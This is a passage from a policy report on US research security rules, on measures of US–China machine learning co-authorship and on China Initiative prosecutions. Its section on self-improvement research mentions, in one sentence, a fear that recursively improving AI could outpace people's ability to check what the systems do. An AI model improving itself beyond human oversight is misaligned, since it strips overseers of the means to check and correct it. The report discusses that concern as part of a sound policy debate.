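# Research security policy and US–China co-authorship in AI research

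## What research security covers and what counts as self-improvement research

Research security is the US government's term for policies meant to keep foreign governments from improperly influencing or exploiting research, above all publicly funded research. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) traces the concern back to at least the 1940s. Agency heads mostly spoke of foreign threats to "research integrity" until January 2021, when President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), the basis for much of today's system. Congress has never defined research security in a statute. The working definition comes from guidance on NSPM-33 and covers the misappropriation of research to the detriment of national or economic security, related breaches of research integrity, and interference by foreign governments.

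China is the country officials most often have in mind. American and Chinese researchers still write machine learning papers together, and since 2018 US prosecutors, funders and conference organisers have tried to limit or police such ties. A US–China co-authored paper has at least one author at a US institution and one at a Chinese institution. Authors are classified by affiliation, the institution they name on the paper, regardless of nationality, so a Chinese citizen on the faculty at Stanford counts as a US author and an American at Tsinghua University in Beijing counts as a Chinese one.

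### How machine learning research is funded and published

Public money reaches academic machine learning mostly through grants. A professor proposes a project to an agency such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, or to one of the Pentagon's research offices. If the agency agrees, the university receives the award and accepts its conditions, and the professor spends much of the money on doctoral students' pay. The conditions can therefore bind people who have never read them. It is also hard to tell exactly which papers a grant has paid for, because a student on a federal stipend may work on four papers in a year, one of them with a former classmate in Shanghai, and time records seldom show how the student's hours were divided among them.

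Companies pay for much of the rest. Google, Meta and Microsoft run laboratories whose staff publish with academics and host doctoral students as interns, as do Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei in China. An internship or a loan of computing power can lead to a joint paper without any federal funding.

Authors usually post a finished paper, often with its code, on a public preprint server before peer review, and anyone can read it within days. In machine learning, the venues that matter most for careers are annual conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Private non-profits organise these conferences, and volunteers review the papers. By the time a conference could reject a paper, its contents have often been public for months.

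### The 1985 directive

In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson studied how American technology was reaching the Soviet Union. It found that a significant amount was getting there by many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication played a minor part. President Reagan then set the policy in the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

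The directive's definition of fundamental research is still in use. It covers basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The drafters distinguished it from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results owners ordinarily withhold for commercial or security reasons. The test is whether people in the field normally publish this kind of work, regardless of how theoretical it is or how useful it would be to an army. Most university machine learning research easily meets this test.

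For work that qualifies as fundamental research, the rule is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security requires control over federally funded work, the funding agency must use classification, which it has to consider before making the award and review periodically afterwards. If the work is not classified, the agency may not restrict how it is conducted or reported, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". An agency that funds an open project on training methods therefore cannot make the researchers withhold a result just because it dislikes it.

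Classification works poorly for a university group because it would exclude every member without a security clearance and stop the group from posting preprints. More than a fifth of STEM graduates from US colleges are foreign-born, according to an Institute for Defense Analyses figure that the Congressional Research Service cites. Officials who worried about China but did not want to classify whole fields therefore had to regulate something other than the research itself.

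The directive left two openings for restrictions. The first is its exception for statutes, which lets Congress legislate any restriction it likes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early commentary on the directive, pairs the academic community's relief with a warning that the text and its cover memorandum left a loophole for control. The second opening is that the directive concerns information and doesn't address who may apply for a grant, what applicants must reveal about themselves, or which partners they may have. Research security developed mostly by regulating these matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies*, an overview updated in November 2026, explains that the framework still works largely by looking for risky relationships and behaviour among people in federally funded research.

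A ban on working with a named university looks much like a restriction on the conduct of research. If Congress has written the ban into law, the directive's exception covers it. A ban that an agency adopts as policy is harder to justify. The agency would presumably argue that choosing whom to fund is different from restricting what they do. Biology partly departs from the overall pattern, since some US policies control even fundamental research on dangerous organisms.

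Successive administrations have kept NSDD-189 in place. In 2019 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the government, called it a cornerstone of fundamental research and noted official reaffirmations in 2001 and 2010. COGR, an association of research institutions, reproduces that finding in its training slides. *JASON Urges Caution in Adding New Research Security Controls* (Taylor, 2024) reports that the panel backed the directive again in a 2024 study for the NSF, and preferred project-by-project review to broad controls on sensitive fields. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the 2024 study also listed four changes since 1985: civilian technology matters more to military strength, academic work is closer to commercial products, the internet has globalised research, and China has become a serious competitor. The first two changes are especially clear in machine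 learning, which is one reason the directive is under strain in that field.

### Where a government can act on a joint paper

There are five points at which a government can intervene, and the choice among them largely decides which papers it can affect.

Research security policy can work through a funding condition, which is a duty or ban that binds researchers or universities because they take government money. A funding condition is simple to administer, but it does not cover work that the grant did not support.

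Research security policy can apply to individual researchers. Agencies require grant applicants to disclose foreign posts and support, and they bar grant holders from malign foreign talent recruitment programs, a legal category of foreign recruitment schemes. Prosecutors can charge a researcher who lies on the forms. These rules do not forbid joint papers themselves, though they may make researchers hesitate to write them.

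Research security policy can target institutions by listing foreign universities or companies and attaching consequences to dealings with them. It can also target the transfer of knowledge through export controls. These cover shipments and files sent abroad, as well as "deemed exports", which occur when someone gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's country.

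Classification can restrict publication. Sanctions can too, in principle, if the law treats reviewing or publishing a paper as a service to a sanctioned body.

A single measure can cover institutions, grants and co-authorship. In May 2026 Senator Banks introduced the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, which has not become law. It would bar anyone working under a federal research award from using the money to collaborate with an organization on a US restricted-party list, or with an individual associated with one. The bill defines collaboration to include co-authorship, so a paper written under the award with such a co-author would be evidence of a violation.

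### The lists

A restricted-party list is any US government list of foreign bodies that is used, by law or by an agency, to ban or limit some dealings with them. The NSF's planned ban on funding certain collaborations draws on 12 such lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. Five lists come up most often in connection with research.

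| List | Who keeps it | What it forbids by its own terms |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1286 list | Department of Defense | Nothing; it names foreign universities and institutes that the Pentagon considers to engage in problematic activity. |
| Section 1260H list | Department of Defense | Nothing; it names Chinese military companies operating in the United States. |
| Entity List | Department of Commerce | Sending specified US-controlled items to a named body without a licence. |
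| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list | Department of the Treasury | Almost all dealings between US persons and the people and bodies named, whose assets are frozen. |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies list | Department of the Treasury | Trading by US persons in the named companies' public securities. |

Only the SDN list comes close to what people usually mean when they say Washington has "blacklisted" a university. *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists*, published by OFAC, the Treasury office that runs the programme, describes a general prohibition on dealing with those named. The Entity List is much narrower. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs it, says in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016) that US companies may deal with a listed body, though it advises caution. The licence requirement applies to exports, and applications usually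 face a presumption of denial, but joint research that stays fundamental can go ahead. The bureau applies a listed university's licence rules to its employees but not to its students, because it considers that students owe the university no comparable duty.

The two Pentagon lists forbid nothing by themselves, but they matter a great deal to researchers because other rules refer to them. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, put 130 academic and research institutions on the latest Section 1286 list. In a separate provision, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding universities' fundamental research in collaboration with listed institutions, subject to waivers, according to the Association of American Universities' summary *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024).

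Research security policy can borrow lists made for other purposes, such as the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, which names 188 entities in its June 2026 version. DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026) describes the underlying law as mainly a disclosure mandate. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) reports that another statute bars the Pentagon from buying directly from listed companies from 30 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, includes a planned ban on fundamental research funding to "high-risk entities" and gives Section 1260H companies as the example.

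This directly affects machine learning because the list includes Alibaba and Baidu, whose research laboratories publish in the field. The Pentagon's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), published in the Federal Register, bases their listing on affiliations with China's state-assets commission and its industry ministry, not on how their scientists behave towards American co-authors. The University of California, San Francisco cautions its researchers that the lists rest on different laws with different restrictions, and that funders may add their own. A listing can therefore affect researchers in ways that the body that made it never considered.

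### Three kinds of self-improvement research

In self-improvement research, AI systems do a substantial part of the work of producing better AI systems, including themselves. The term covers activities that differ considerably in cost, secrecy and who carries them out.

In the cheapest kind of self-improvement research, models generate their own training tasks and feedback. Training a language model to reason normally requires a set of problems and a way to mark the answers. Here the model writes the problems itself, for instance by composing a short program and asking what input would produce a given output. It then attempts them, and a checker scores the attempts, either by running the program or by using a model as a judge. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the improved model then writes harder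 problems. A university group can do this with a small model and a modest number of rented chips.

Researchers also study agents that rewrite their own code. An agent is a language model together with the software around it, which includes its instructions, its tools and the loop that determines its next step. Researchers give the agent access to that software, and the agent proposes a change. The changed version is then run on a set of test tasks, and if the score improves, it becomes a starting point for further changes. The weights of the underlying model often stay fixed, so only the software around it improves. Academic groups can afford this work too, although running the model can be expensive.

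The last kind takes place inside companies, where AI systems run AI experiments. A system suggests a change to a training recipe, writes the code, launches a run on the company's computing cluster, reads the results and picks the next experiment, while people supervise to varying degrees. The company uses the findings in its next model and has strong commercial reasons to keep the details private.

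The kinds of self-improvement research differ in status under the 1985 definition. University work on self-generated training tasks or self-modifying agents is fundamental research in the ordinary sense, because researchers routinely publish it. A company's internal programme is proprietary, so NSDD-189 does not protect it, and rules attached to federal research grants do not apply to it unless federal money is involved. Many machine learning researchers now have an AI assistant write some of their code, so any rule based on "a substantial part of the work" would need to specify how much is substantial.

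Some people want to restrict self-improvement research because they fear that each improvement could speed up the next until people can no longer check what the systems are doing. Others worry more about rivalry between states and would not want American researchers to help a Chinese laboratory develop self-improving AI first. In its 2026 strategy, the White House accepts that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, could bring fundamentally new threats, but it wants the United States to respond by leading its development.

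### Four questions for any measure

Measures that look alike on paper can work quite differently, and four questions help to tell them apart.

1. What triggers the measure? It might be a federal grant, a false statement on a form, a name on a list or the subject of the research. A measure triggered by a partner's name is blind to what the paper is about.
2. Whom does it reach? A funding condition can bind a professor and the students on the grant while leaving a colleague down the corridor, paid by a company, free to write the same paper with the same partner.
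3. What does it cost to evade? Moving a project to another source of money may take real effort. Leaving an affiliation off a preprint takes a few seconds, though lying to a federal agency about it can be a crime.
4. What did it do to joint research? The raw number of US–China papers is a weak guide, because visa policy, the pandemic and China's own rules have also affected who works with whom. Better evidence compares the researchers a measure touched with similar researchers it did not, and asks whether they stopped collaborating, changed partners or only changed what they wrote down.

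## How much machine learning research the US and China write together

About 3% of papers at the NeurIPS conference have authors in both the US and China, according to an analysis WIRED published in January 2026. The count was 141 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024.

The number of joint papers at NeurIPS rose by about 5 percent, but their share fell from about 3.0 to 2.7 percent because the conference grew by nearly 18 percent. Keeping the same share in 2025 would have taken about 158 joint papers, 17 more than WIRED found. If papers were independent draws from a stable population, a gap this large would appear about one time in three. WIRED also used an AI tool to classify the papers, and 17 papers are only 0.3 percent of the 2025 total, so a few misread affiliations could create the drop or hide a bigger one. It seems fairest to call joint work at the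 conference flat over the two years.

Whether 3 percent is a lot depends on how much the two countries publish. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), an article on the dispute over the conference's sanctions rule, cites an analysis by the mapping tool AI World in which China overtook the United States in NeurIPS papers in 2025 and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor. The news site KrASIA reports that Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences came directly after Google in the same data. If each country had authors on 40 percent of the papers, a round figure used only for illustration, about one in fifteen of each country's papers would have a co-author from the other.

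### Longer series

Counts for AI as a whole go back further and show rapid growth followed by a slowdown. Joint US–China AI publications grew about fourfold between 2010 and 2021, according to Stanford University's 2023 AI Index, as quoted in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). In 2021 they grew by only 2.1 percent, the smallest rise in the series. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, put the 2021 increase at about 3 percent. Joint papers across all fields had already started to decline, falling 5 percent that year according to Japanese government analysts cited by ETO.

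In *Science and Public Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the history of AI collaboration into four phases, based on a survey of 1.4 million publications. From 2000 to 2009, Western countries led a network with a single centre. China's rise between 2010 and 2016 gave the network a second centre. Collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, though it was already under political strain. They describe 2022 to 2025 as a period of "strategic bifurcation". China now publishes the most, but the United States still has more structural influence in the network. The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme, ran from 2018 to 2022, mostly during the peak phase. If it reduced joint AI work, the effect was either too small to show at this scale or slow to arrive.

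Li and colleagues come closest to studying machine learning specifically. They collected 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 and split them into five subfields, including machine learning, which consists of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Their main measure of international work is the share of author pairs that cross a border. A paper with five authors has ten pairs, so if one author works abroad, four pairs cross a border and the paper scores 40 percent. In machine learning, cross-border pairs fell to 4.952 percent of the total in 2020–24, well below every other subfield. US–China work made up about 8 percent of international links in machine learning, against about 12.4 percent across all five subfields, and American machine learning researchers worked more with British and German colleagues than with Chinese ones. Li and colleagues infer that the fall in international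 papers is related to a fall in US–China papers, and speculate that worsening relations between the governments are the cause.

Larger teams may explain part of this result, because they lower the pair measure even when no one ends a collaboration. A single foreign author is in two thirds of the pairs on a three-person paper but only a fifth on a ten-person paper, and teams in all five subfields have grown. Team size can't be the whole explanation, because the share of machine learning papers with authors in more than one country also dropped sharply in 2020–24.

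The second problem, missing affiliation data, is harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues took their affiliations from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly papers. Hung (2025) points out in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* that affiliation data exist for only about 51 percent of the AI publications in OpenAlex. A foreign co-author with no recorded institution is left out of the count. Li and colleagues also found that the share of machine learning papers with an industry author fell to 11.43 percent in the same five years, which is surprising because companies were investing heavily in the field. They suggest that companies moved their work in-house. Gaps in the affiliation records are at least as plausible an explanation, and would produce both falls.

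Across all fields of science, joint US–China papers peaked at about 55,000 in 2017 and fell to about 45,000 by 2022, according to National Science Foundation figures cited by Simon and Wagner (2025). Their paper, *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, was written for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomacy over military intervention. Data from the company Clarivate show a fall of nearly 20 percent between 2017 and 2024. Joint papers grew at double-digit annual rates from 2005 until the peak.

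The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that has long warned about research ties with China, examined more than 7 million papers on 74 critical technologies, including AI. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019. In 2016, nearly half of China's international collaborations in these technologies involved American scientists; now just over a quarter do.

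ASPI also adjusts for growth in research output. It gives each joint paper a weight, which is smaller when the paper also has authors from other countries. It then divides the two countries' weighted total by the geometric mean of their research outputs, which is the square root of their product. If China's output quadruples and America's stays the same, the geometric mean doubles, so the weighted total must also double for this "collaboration intensity" to stay the same. By this measure, US–China collaboration is gradually returning to its 2005 level.

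### Comparing actual links with chance

Dividing by output corrects for size but does not show how much collaboration to expect. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) address this by estimating how often two countries would write together if links between countries formed at random.

A raw count of co-authored papers mostly picks out the big countries. Gallo and colleagues give the example of France, which wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia in 2021. France accounted for about 5 percent of Italy's 3,630 international collaborations that year, but almost 15 percent of Tunisia's 352. To correct for country size, they took nearly 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and followed the same procedure for each year.

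1. They drew a network in which each country is a point, and the line between two countries carries the number of papers they wrote together that year.
2. They generated 500 random versions of the network. Each country keeps, on average, its number of partner countries and its total number of collaborations, but who works with whom is otherwise left to chance.
3. They averaged the joint papers of each pair of countries over the 500 versions, which gives the expected number.
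4. They subtracted the expected number from the real one and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the random versions differ among themselves. The result is a z-score: z = (actual − expected) / standard deviation.

A z-score above 2 means that two countries collaborate clearly more than chance predicts, and a negative score means that they collaborate less. Averaged over 2017 to 2021, the United States had scores above 2 with 46 countries and China with only 17, mostly neighbours and countries with strong historical ties, such as Pakistan. The US–China score was below 2. Collaboration between the two countries has fallen further below the level chance predicts since 2000, even though they have written more AI papers together than any other pair since 2008 and the number was still rising when the data ended.

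These two facts are compatible because the expected number depends on the product of the two countries' totals. In a simplified example that ignores the number of partners, countries A and B each have 100 international collaborations, and the totals of all countries add up to 1,000. B accounts for a tenth of that, so by chance it would have about a tenth of A's collaborations, or 10 joint papers (100 × 100 / 1,000). Some years later, A and B have 300 collaborations each and the overall total is 2,000, so the expected number rises to 45 (300 × 300 / 2,000). If A and B actually went from 10 joint papers to 20, their joint work doubled but ended up at less than half the expected number. With a standard deviation of 8, their z-score would have gone from 0 to about −3.

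Gallo and colleagues repeated the exercise with two other ways of randomising the network and got the same divergence, so the result doesn't depend on one model. Their conclusion that the two countries are "holding back" is less certain, because the random networks leave out distance, language and ties between former classmates, and the shortfall may have nothing to do with reluctance. Big producers of AI research mostly diverge from one another in this analysis. Britain, Germany, Italy and France collaborate significantly with smaller European neighbours but not with each other, and nobody attributes that to research security. The evidence for something particular to China comes more from the comparison over time, in which Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China.

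By this stage the word "decline" can refer to several different things, and the measures behind it have different weaknesses.

| Measure | Used by | What lowers it when the number of joint papers stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all papers | WIRED | More papers by anyone else |
| Share of author pairs | Li and colleagues | Larger teams |
| Joint papers relative to both countries' output | ASPI | More domestic papers in either country |
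| Joint papers relative to chance | Gallo and colleagues | More papers with third countries |

### Policy or China's own growth

ASPI thinks policy measures adopted since the late 2010s explain the change. Joint work began to fall in 2019, shortly after the US government began treating research ties as a security risk. Simon and Wagner found that between 2017 and 2024, while US–China papers fell, US–EU papers grew by 21 percent, US–Japan papers held steady and US–India papers nearly doubled, so US researchers were not withdrawing from foreign partners in general.

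Simon and Wagner also find that the trend differs by subject. Over a decade, joint work on genetic associations and epidemiology rose by about 78 percent, while joint work on "advanced neural network applications" fell by about 54 percent. They read this as a deliberate narrowing in sensitive areas. For machine learning, the neural network figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it tracks a topic label in a database, and labels in a fast-moving field fall out of use as researchers move to newer methods with other names. Joint work on water treatment by advanced oxidation and on urban transport also fell by about 46 percent each, and neither seems likely to be a priority for American counter-intelligence. Simon and Wagner note that many of the shrinking topics appear in Beijing's Made in China 2025 plan, which suggests that Chinese policy contributed to the decline as well as American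 policy.

The timing also fits the policy explanation poorly. In the all-field data, co-authorship peaked in 2017, the year before the Justice Department launched the China Initiative. Papers often take a year or more to reach a journal after a project starts, so the first part of the fall must reflect decisions researchers made before the programme existed. In AI, the gap that Gallo and colleagues measure had been widening since the 2000s.

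The main rival explanation is that China's own research capacity grew. Wagner, the co-author of the Quincy paper, argues for it in a 2026 conference draft, *The Securitization of Science*, using data on China's publications with all foreign partners. China's output rose from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, and papers with only Chinese authors rose from about 464,000 to 1.08 million. By subtraction, internationally co-authored papers also rose, from about 140,000 to 230,000. Their share fell because domestic papers grew faster, so Wagner does not see the falling share as a retreat from collaboration.

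Earlier figures show the same thing. Scientific American reported that 26.6 percent of China's articles, roughly 110,000, had international co-authors in 2018. By 2023 the share had fallen to 19.4 percent, but China's total had grown to 759,000 articles, so the number with international co-authors rose to about 147,000.

Wagner finds that the share of papers with foreign co-authors fell in every field. It fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, physics and materials science, and by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and the health professions. If security policy were driving the change, the share should have fallen most in the first group, which includes the fields that worry governments. Wagner concludes that governments made all collaboration more troublesome, and that researchers dropped the ties they valued least.

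This is a good argument against the idea that policy removed only sensitive collaborations, but a weaker one against the idea that policy contributed to the decline at all. Some American measures affected medicine most, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH) inquiries into its grant holders' foreign ties, so policy could partly explain steep falls in health fields. Starting levels also matter, because a field where half the papers are international can fall by more percentage points than one where a fifth are.

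The larger difficulty is that Wagner's data combine all of China's partner countries. If a computer scientist in Beijing replaced a co-author in California with one in Singapore, the figures would not change. Wagner's two papers may seem to disagree because Chinese computer scientists kept up their international work but moved it away from the United States. The figures in Scientific American suggest that this happened in science generally, since most of the fall in China's international share came from papers with Americans. ASPI likewise finds that China's ties with Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran strengthened as those with the United States weakened.

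Faster domestic growth can lower the share of joint papers, but it cannot reduce their number from 55,000 to 45,000. It also doesn't explain the gap that Gallo and colleagues found, because their network excludes papers written within a single country. The capacity argument accounts for both only if Chinese researchers also came to need American partners less and so stopped seeking them out. That is quite plausible. By 2024 or 2025, China's domestic papers had reached about the world average in citations, adjusted for field and year, and Simon and Wagner report that since 2018 more Chinese students and scholars have returned from the United States than have gone there. Some Chinese groups now avoid American partners by choice, but partly because they have seen what happened to colleagues in the United States, so the two explanations overlap.

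Wagner also checked whether researchers had changed how they describe their work. In samples of computer science abstracts from before and after 2018, terms such as "jamming" and "spoofing" fell much more in papers with Chinese affiliations than in the field worldwide, while "agriculture" and "education" rose faster. Wagner, who calls the analysis preliminary, takes this as a sign that researchers were avoiding sensitive vocabulary, but the evidence is mixed at best. "Facial recognition" vanished from the Chinese sample, yet its synonym "face recognition" fell about as much in Chinese papers (31 percent) as it did worldwide (32 percent). "Drone" rose more than sevenfold in the Chinese papers, which would be unexpected if researchers were avoiding sensitive terms.

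Other factors may have contributed to the decline in US–China co-authorship. The pandemic cut travel in 2020 and 2021, and language models may have made it less useful to have a native English speaker on the team. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) examined papers in the journal *PLOS ONE* and found that first authors who were not native English speakers had 36 percent lower odds of including a native-speaking co-author in 2025 than in 2019. The odds began falling again in 2023, after the pandemic disruption had eased and ChatGPT had appeared. The paper presents the link to language models as a hypothesis and acknowledges that politics may also have contributed.

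Citations are another measure of scientific exchange between the two countries, and citing a paper requires no partner or disclosure form. Noy's *US-China, STEM Researchers, and Students* summarises work by a group of economists who used Britain as a comparison and found that Chinese citations of American papers fell by 6.5 percent after 2015, and by 10 percent for recent papers. American citations of Chinese papers showed no significant fall. No American rule stops Chinese researchers from citing public papers, so some of the decline must come from changes in how they work or what they read.

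Wagner says the co-authorship data cannot show whether a particular policy caused any of the changes. In AI, growing Chinese capacity seems to explain much of the falling share, and politics seems to explain some of the shift away from American partners, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Narrower studies of the China Initiative prosecutions and the NIH inquiries provide better evidence of cause because they have comparison groups.

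### What the counts miss

Because the statistics go by affiliation, they leave out Chinese scientists working in American laboratories, the most common form of contact between the two research communities. KrASIA describes US companies and universities as relying heavily on Chinese talent. If a Chinese doctoral student leaves Berkeley for a job in Hangzhou and then finishes another paper with their old supervisor, that paper counts as US–China, although their earlier ones did not. The number of joint papers can therefore rise for a few years when many students return to China, even if fewer Chinese researchers are moving to the US.

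Some researchers hold posts in both countries. A paper by four people in Beijing, one of whom also has a visiting appointment in Texas, may count as a joint paper although nobody in Texas worked on it. Hung warns that databases treat such cases inconsistently. The count can also be too low, because when an author leaves off an affiliation to avoid questions, it falls even though the work continues.

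Corporate laboratories also make it harder to decide which papers count as US–China. Among the conference papers examined in *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Microsoft Research Asia had the most of any company laboratory, with 612, ahead of Alibaba with 544. Microsoft is American, but the laboratory's main site is in Beijing, so a paper it writes with Tsinghua is Chinese by location and US–China by ownership. There were only 141 joint papers at NeurIPS in 2025, so the choice between location and ownership could easily change the total by more than it changes from one year to the next. OpenAlex also gives Hong Kong a separate code from mainland China, so studies that follow those codes do not count a paper between Stanford and a Hong Kong university as US–China.

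Companies also do much research that they never publish. As American researchers move from universities into company laboratories, some of their work no longer appears in the published record. Hung suggests that this partly explains why the American share of AI papers has fallen while American companies remain commercially dominant. Companies probably keep a large part of self-improvement research private, and none of the series separates out the part that is published, so no one can say whether US–China papers are more or less common there than the NeurIPS average. The published record also omits collaborations that researchers considered and then dropped, so Wagner treats it as a lower bound on the effect of policy.

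A count also gives every paper the same weight. In *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) studied more than 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers and found that joint work has more impact than work either country does without the other. This may only be because strong researchers are more likely to find partners abroad. Even so, if joint papers are better than average, losing a hundred of them does more harm than losing a hundred ordinary ones.

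Researchers in each country also build on the other's models without direct contact. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) cites a WIRED analysis of the 2025 NeurIPS papers, which found that Meta's Llama models were a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions and that Alibaba's Qwen models featured in more than 60 papers by US authors. Together that is more than the 141 papers the two countries wrote jointly, though the groups can overlap. A research team that downloads and retrains Qwen benefits from Alibaba's research without a co-author, shared grant or foreign affiliation that a funder could notice.

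## The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. The programme, led by John Demers, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, set priorities for federal prosecutors and the FBI among existing crimes rather than creating new ones. The department's *Attorney General Jeff Session's China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) lists ten goals. Most concern matters that have little to do with universities, such as stolen trade secrets, unregistered foreign agents, supply chains and bribery by Chinese companies.

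The initiative covered academics under its second goal, an enforcement strategy for "non-traditional collectors". The term refers to people who gather technology for a foreign government without being professional spies, and the fact sheet's examples are researchers in laboratories, universities and the defence industry. FBI Director Christopher Wray also applied the term to graduate students, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021).

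The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, but a professor who publishes everything usually has no secret to pass on. Agents could sometimes prove that a professor had a second post in China, or Chinese funding, and had not told the university or the funder, so prosecutors charged the concealment instead.

### How an omission becomes a federal crime

The legal theory works in four steps.

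1. A funder asks applicants about their outside posts and support. The NSF has required some disclosure of foreign activities since 1978, as Smith and Pilz (2022), in *Protecting Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the U.S. Government's Crackdown*, explain. Historically it did not check the answers itself and relied on universities, which collect their own annual forms from staff.
2. The researcher leaves out a Chinese post, grant or recruitment contract.
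3. If the omission was deliberate, prosecutors can charge a false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. They have argued that this includes an answer on a university's internal form, because the university manages the federal grant.
4. If the researcher used the omission to win or keep a grant, prosecutors can add wire fraud, which is a scheme to obtain money or property by deceit using electronic communications. The grant money is the property, and each email or invoice can support a separate count.

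Prosecutors have to show that the lie was material, meaning that it could have influenced a decision by the body it was addressed to, but not that any technology went to China or that anything was wrong with the research. A deliberate lie about a hobby on a grant form is therefore not a crime. The fraud charge also raises the question of whether a funder has lost anything if it received the research it paid for.

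### Four professors

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, was the first professor to stand trial under the programme. Congress bars NASA from funding bilateral work with "China or a Chinese-owned company", and prosecutors alleged that Hu caused his university to certify falsely that it was complying with this ban by hiding a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology. The six charges rested on routine paperwork, including a $5,000 invoice that was the basis for one count of wire fraud.

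A jury failed to agree in June 2021, and in September the trial judge, Thomas Varlan, acquitted Hu on every count. *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (2021), the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, gives as one of two reasons for rejecting the fraud charges that NASA wanted research on a particular topic and got it. An investigator from NASA's own inspector general testified that Hu "did not steal money from NASA". Varlan used an example from an earlier case, in which a seller wins a sale by pretending to be the buyer's long-lost cousin. The buyer might not have bought otherwise, but still gets the promised goods at the promised price. Varlan did not accept the prosecutors' argument that NASA had bargained for a researcher who would not put it in breach of the ban.

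That first reason became much weaker after *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that someone who wins a contract through a material lie can be guilty of wire fraud without intending to cause the victim economic loss. A prosecutor bringing Hu's case now would have a better answer to the cousin example.

Varlan's second reason, which was independent of that question, was that there was too little evidence that Hu knew the ban applied to his Beijing post. NASA had issued guidance that Chinese universities counted as Chinese companies, but Hu's contracts did not include it, and the Tennessee university had told its professors that the restriction did not apply to faculty, staff and students. When an administrator asked Hu for a "China Assurance", he sent a letter from a laboratory in Hefei describing a long-term collaboration, which suggests that he was not trying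 to hide his Chinese ties.

Even the duty to disclose the post to the university was in dispute. The Beijing contract paid about $4,700 a month and required at least two months' work a year. Two months' pay would be about $9,400, and the Tennessee conflict-of-interest policy gave payments above $10,000 as its example of what to report.

Agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, at home in front of family members in January 2021. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and filing a false tax return. The alleged omissions concerned a substantial Department of Energy grant, according to a law firm note by McEvoy and Farrenkopf (2022). Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins on the Dismissal* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2022) attributes the decision to new information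 about whether the omissions were material to the grant review. The day after the dismissal, the government agreed to drop 58 of 59 counts against Simon Ang, an electrical engineer at the University of Arkansas, according to Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022). Ang pleaded guilty to the remaining count, making a false statement to the FBI.

Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, came to the FBI's attention because of a quarrel over authorship. A visiting scholar threatened to report Tao as a "tech spy" unless he paid $300,000. When Tao ignored the demand, the scholar sent the FBI an anonymous tip, and later impersonated other people to make further accusations. The FBI found no espionage, but it did find that China's education ministry had named Tao a distinguished professor at Fuzhou University, which had sent him drafts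 of a full-time, five-year contract.

Tao clearly tried to hide this. He asked a Kansas colleague whether he could split his time between two universities, but said the other one was in Germany. In September 2018 he left the outside-activities section of the Kansas form blank. He spent most of his time in China from that December until his arrest in August 2019.

Prosecutors charged Tao with ten counts and dropped two before trial. In 2022 a jury acquitted him on four and convicted him on four. The trial judge then overturned the three fraud convictions, finding no scheme to deprive the university or the agencies of money or property. The remaining conviction was for making a false statement by leaving a section of the form blank. The appeals court reversed it by two votes to one in *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (Moritz, 2024).

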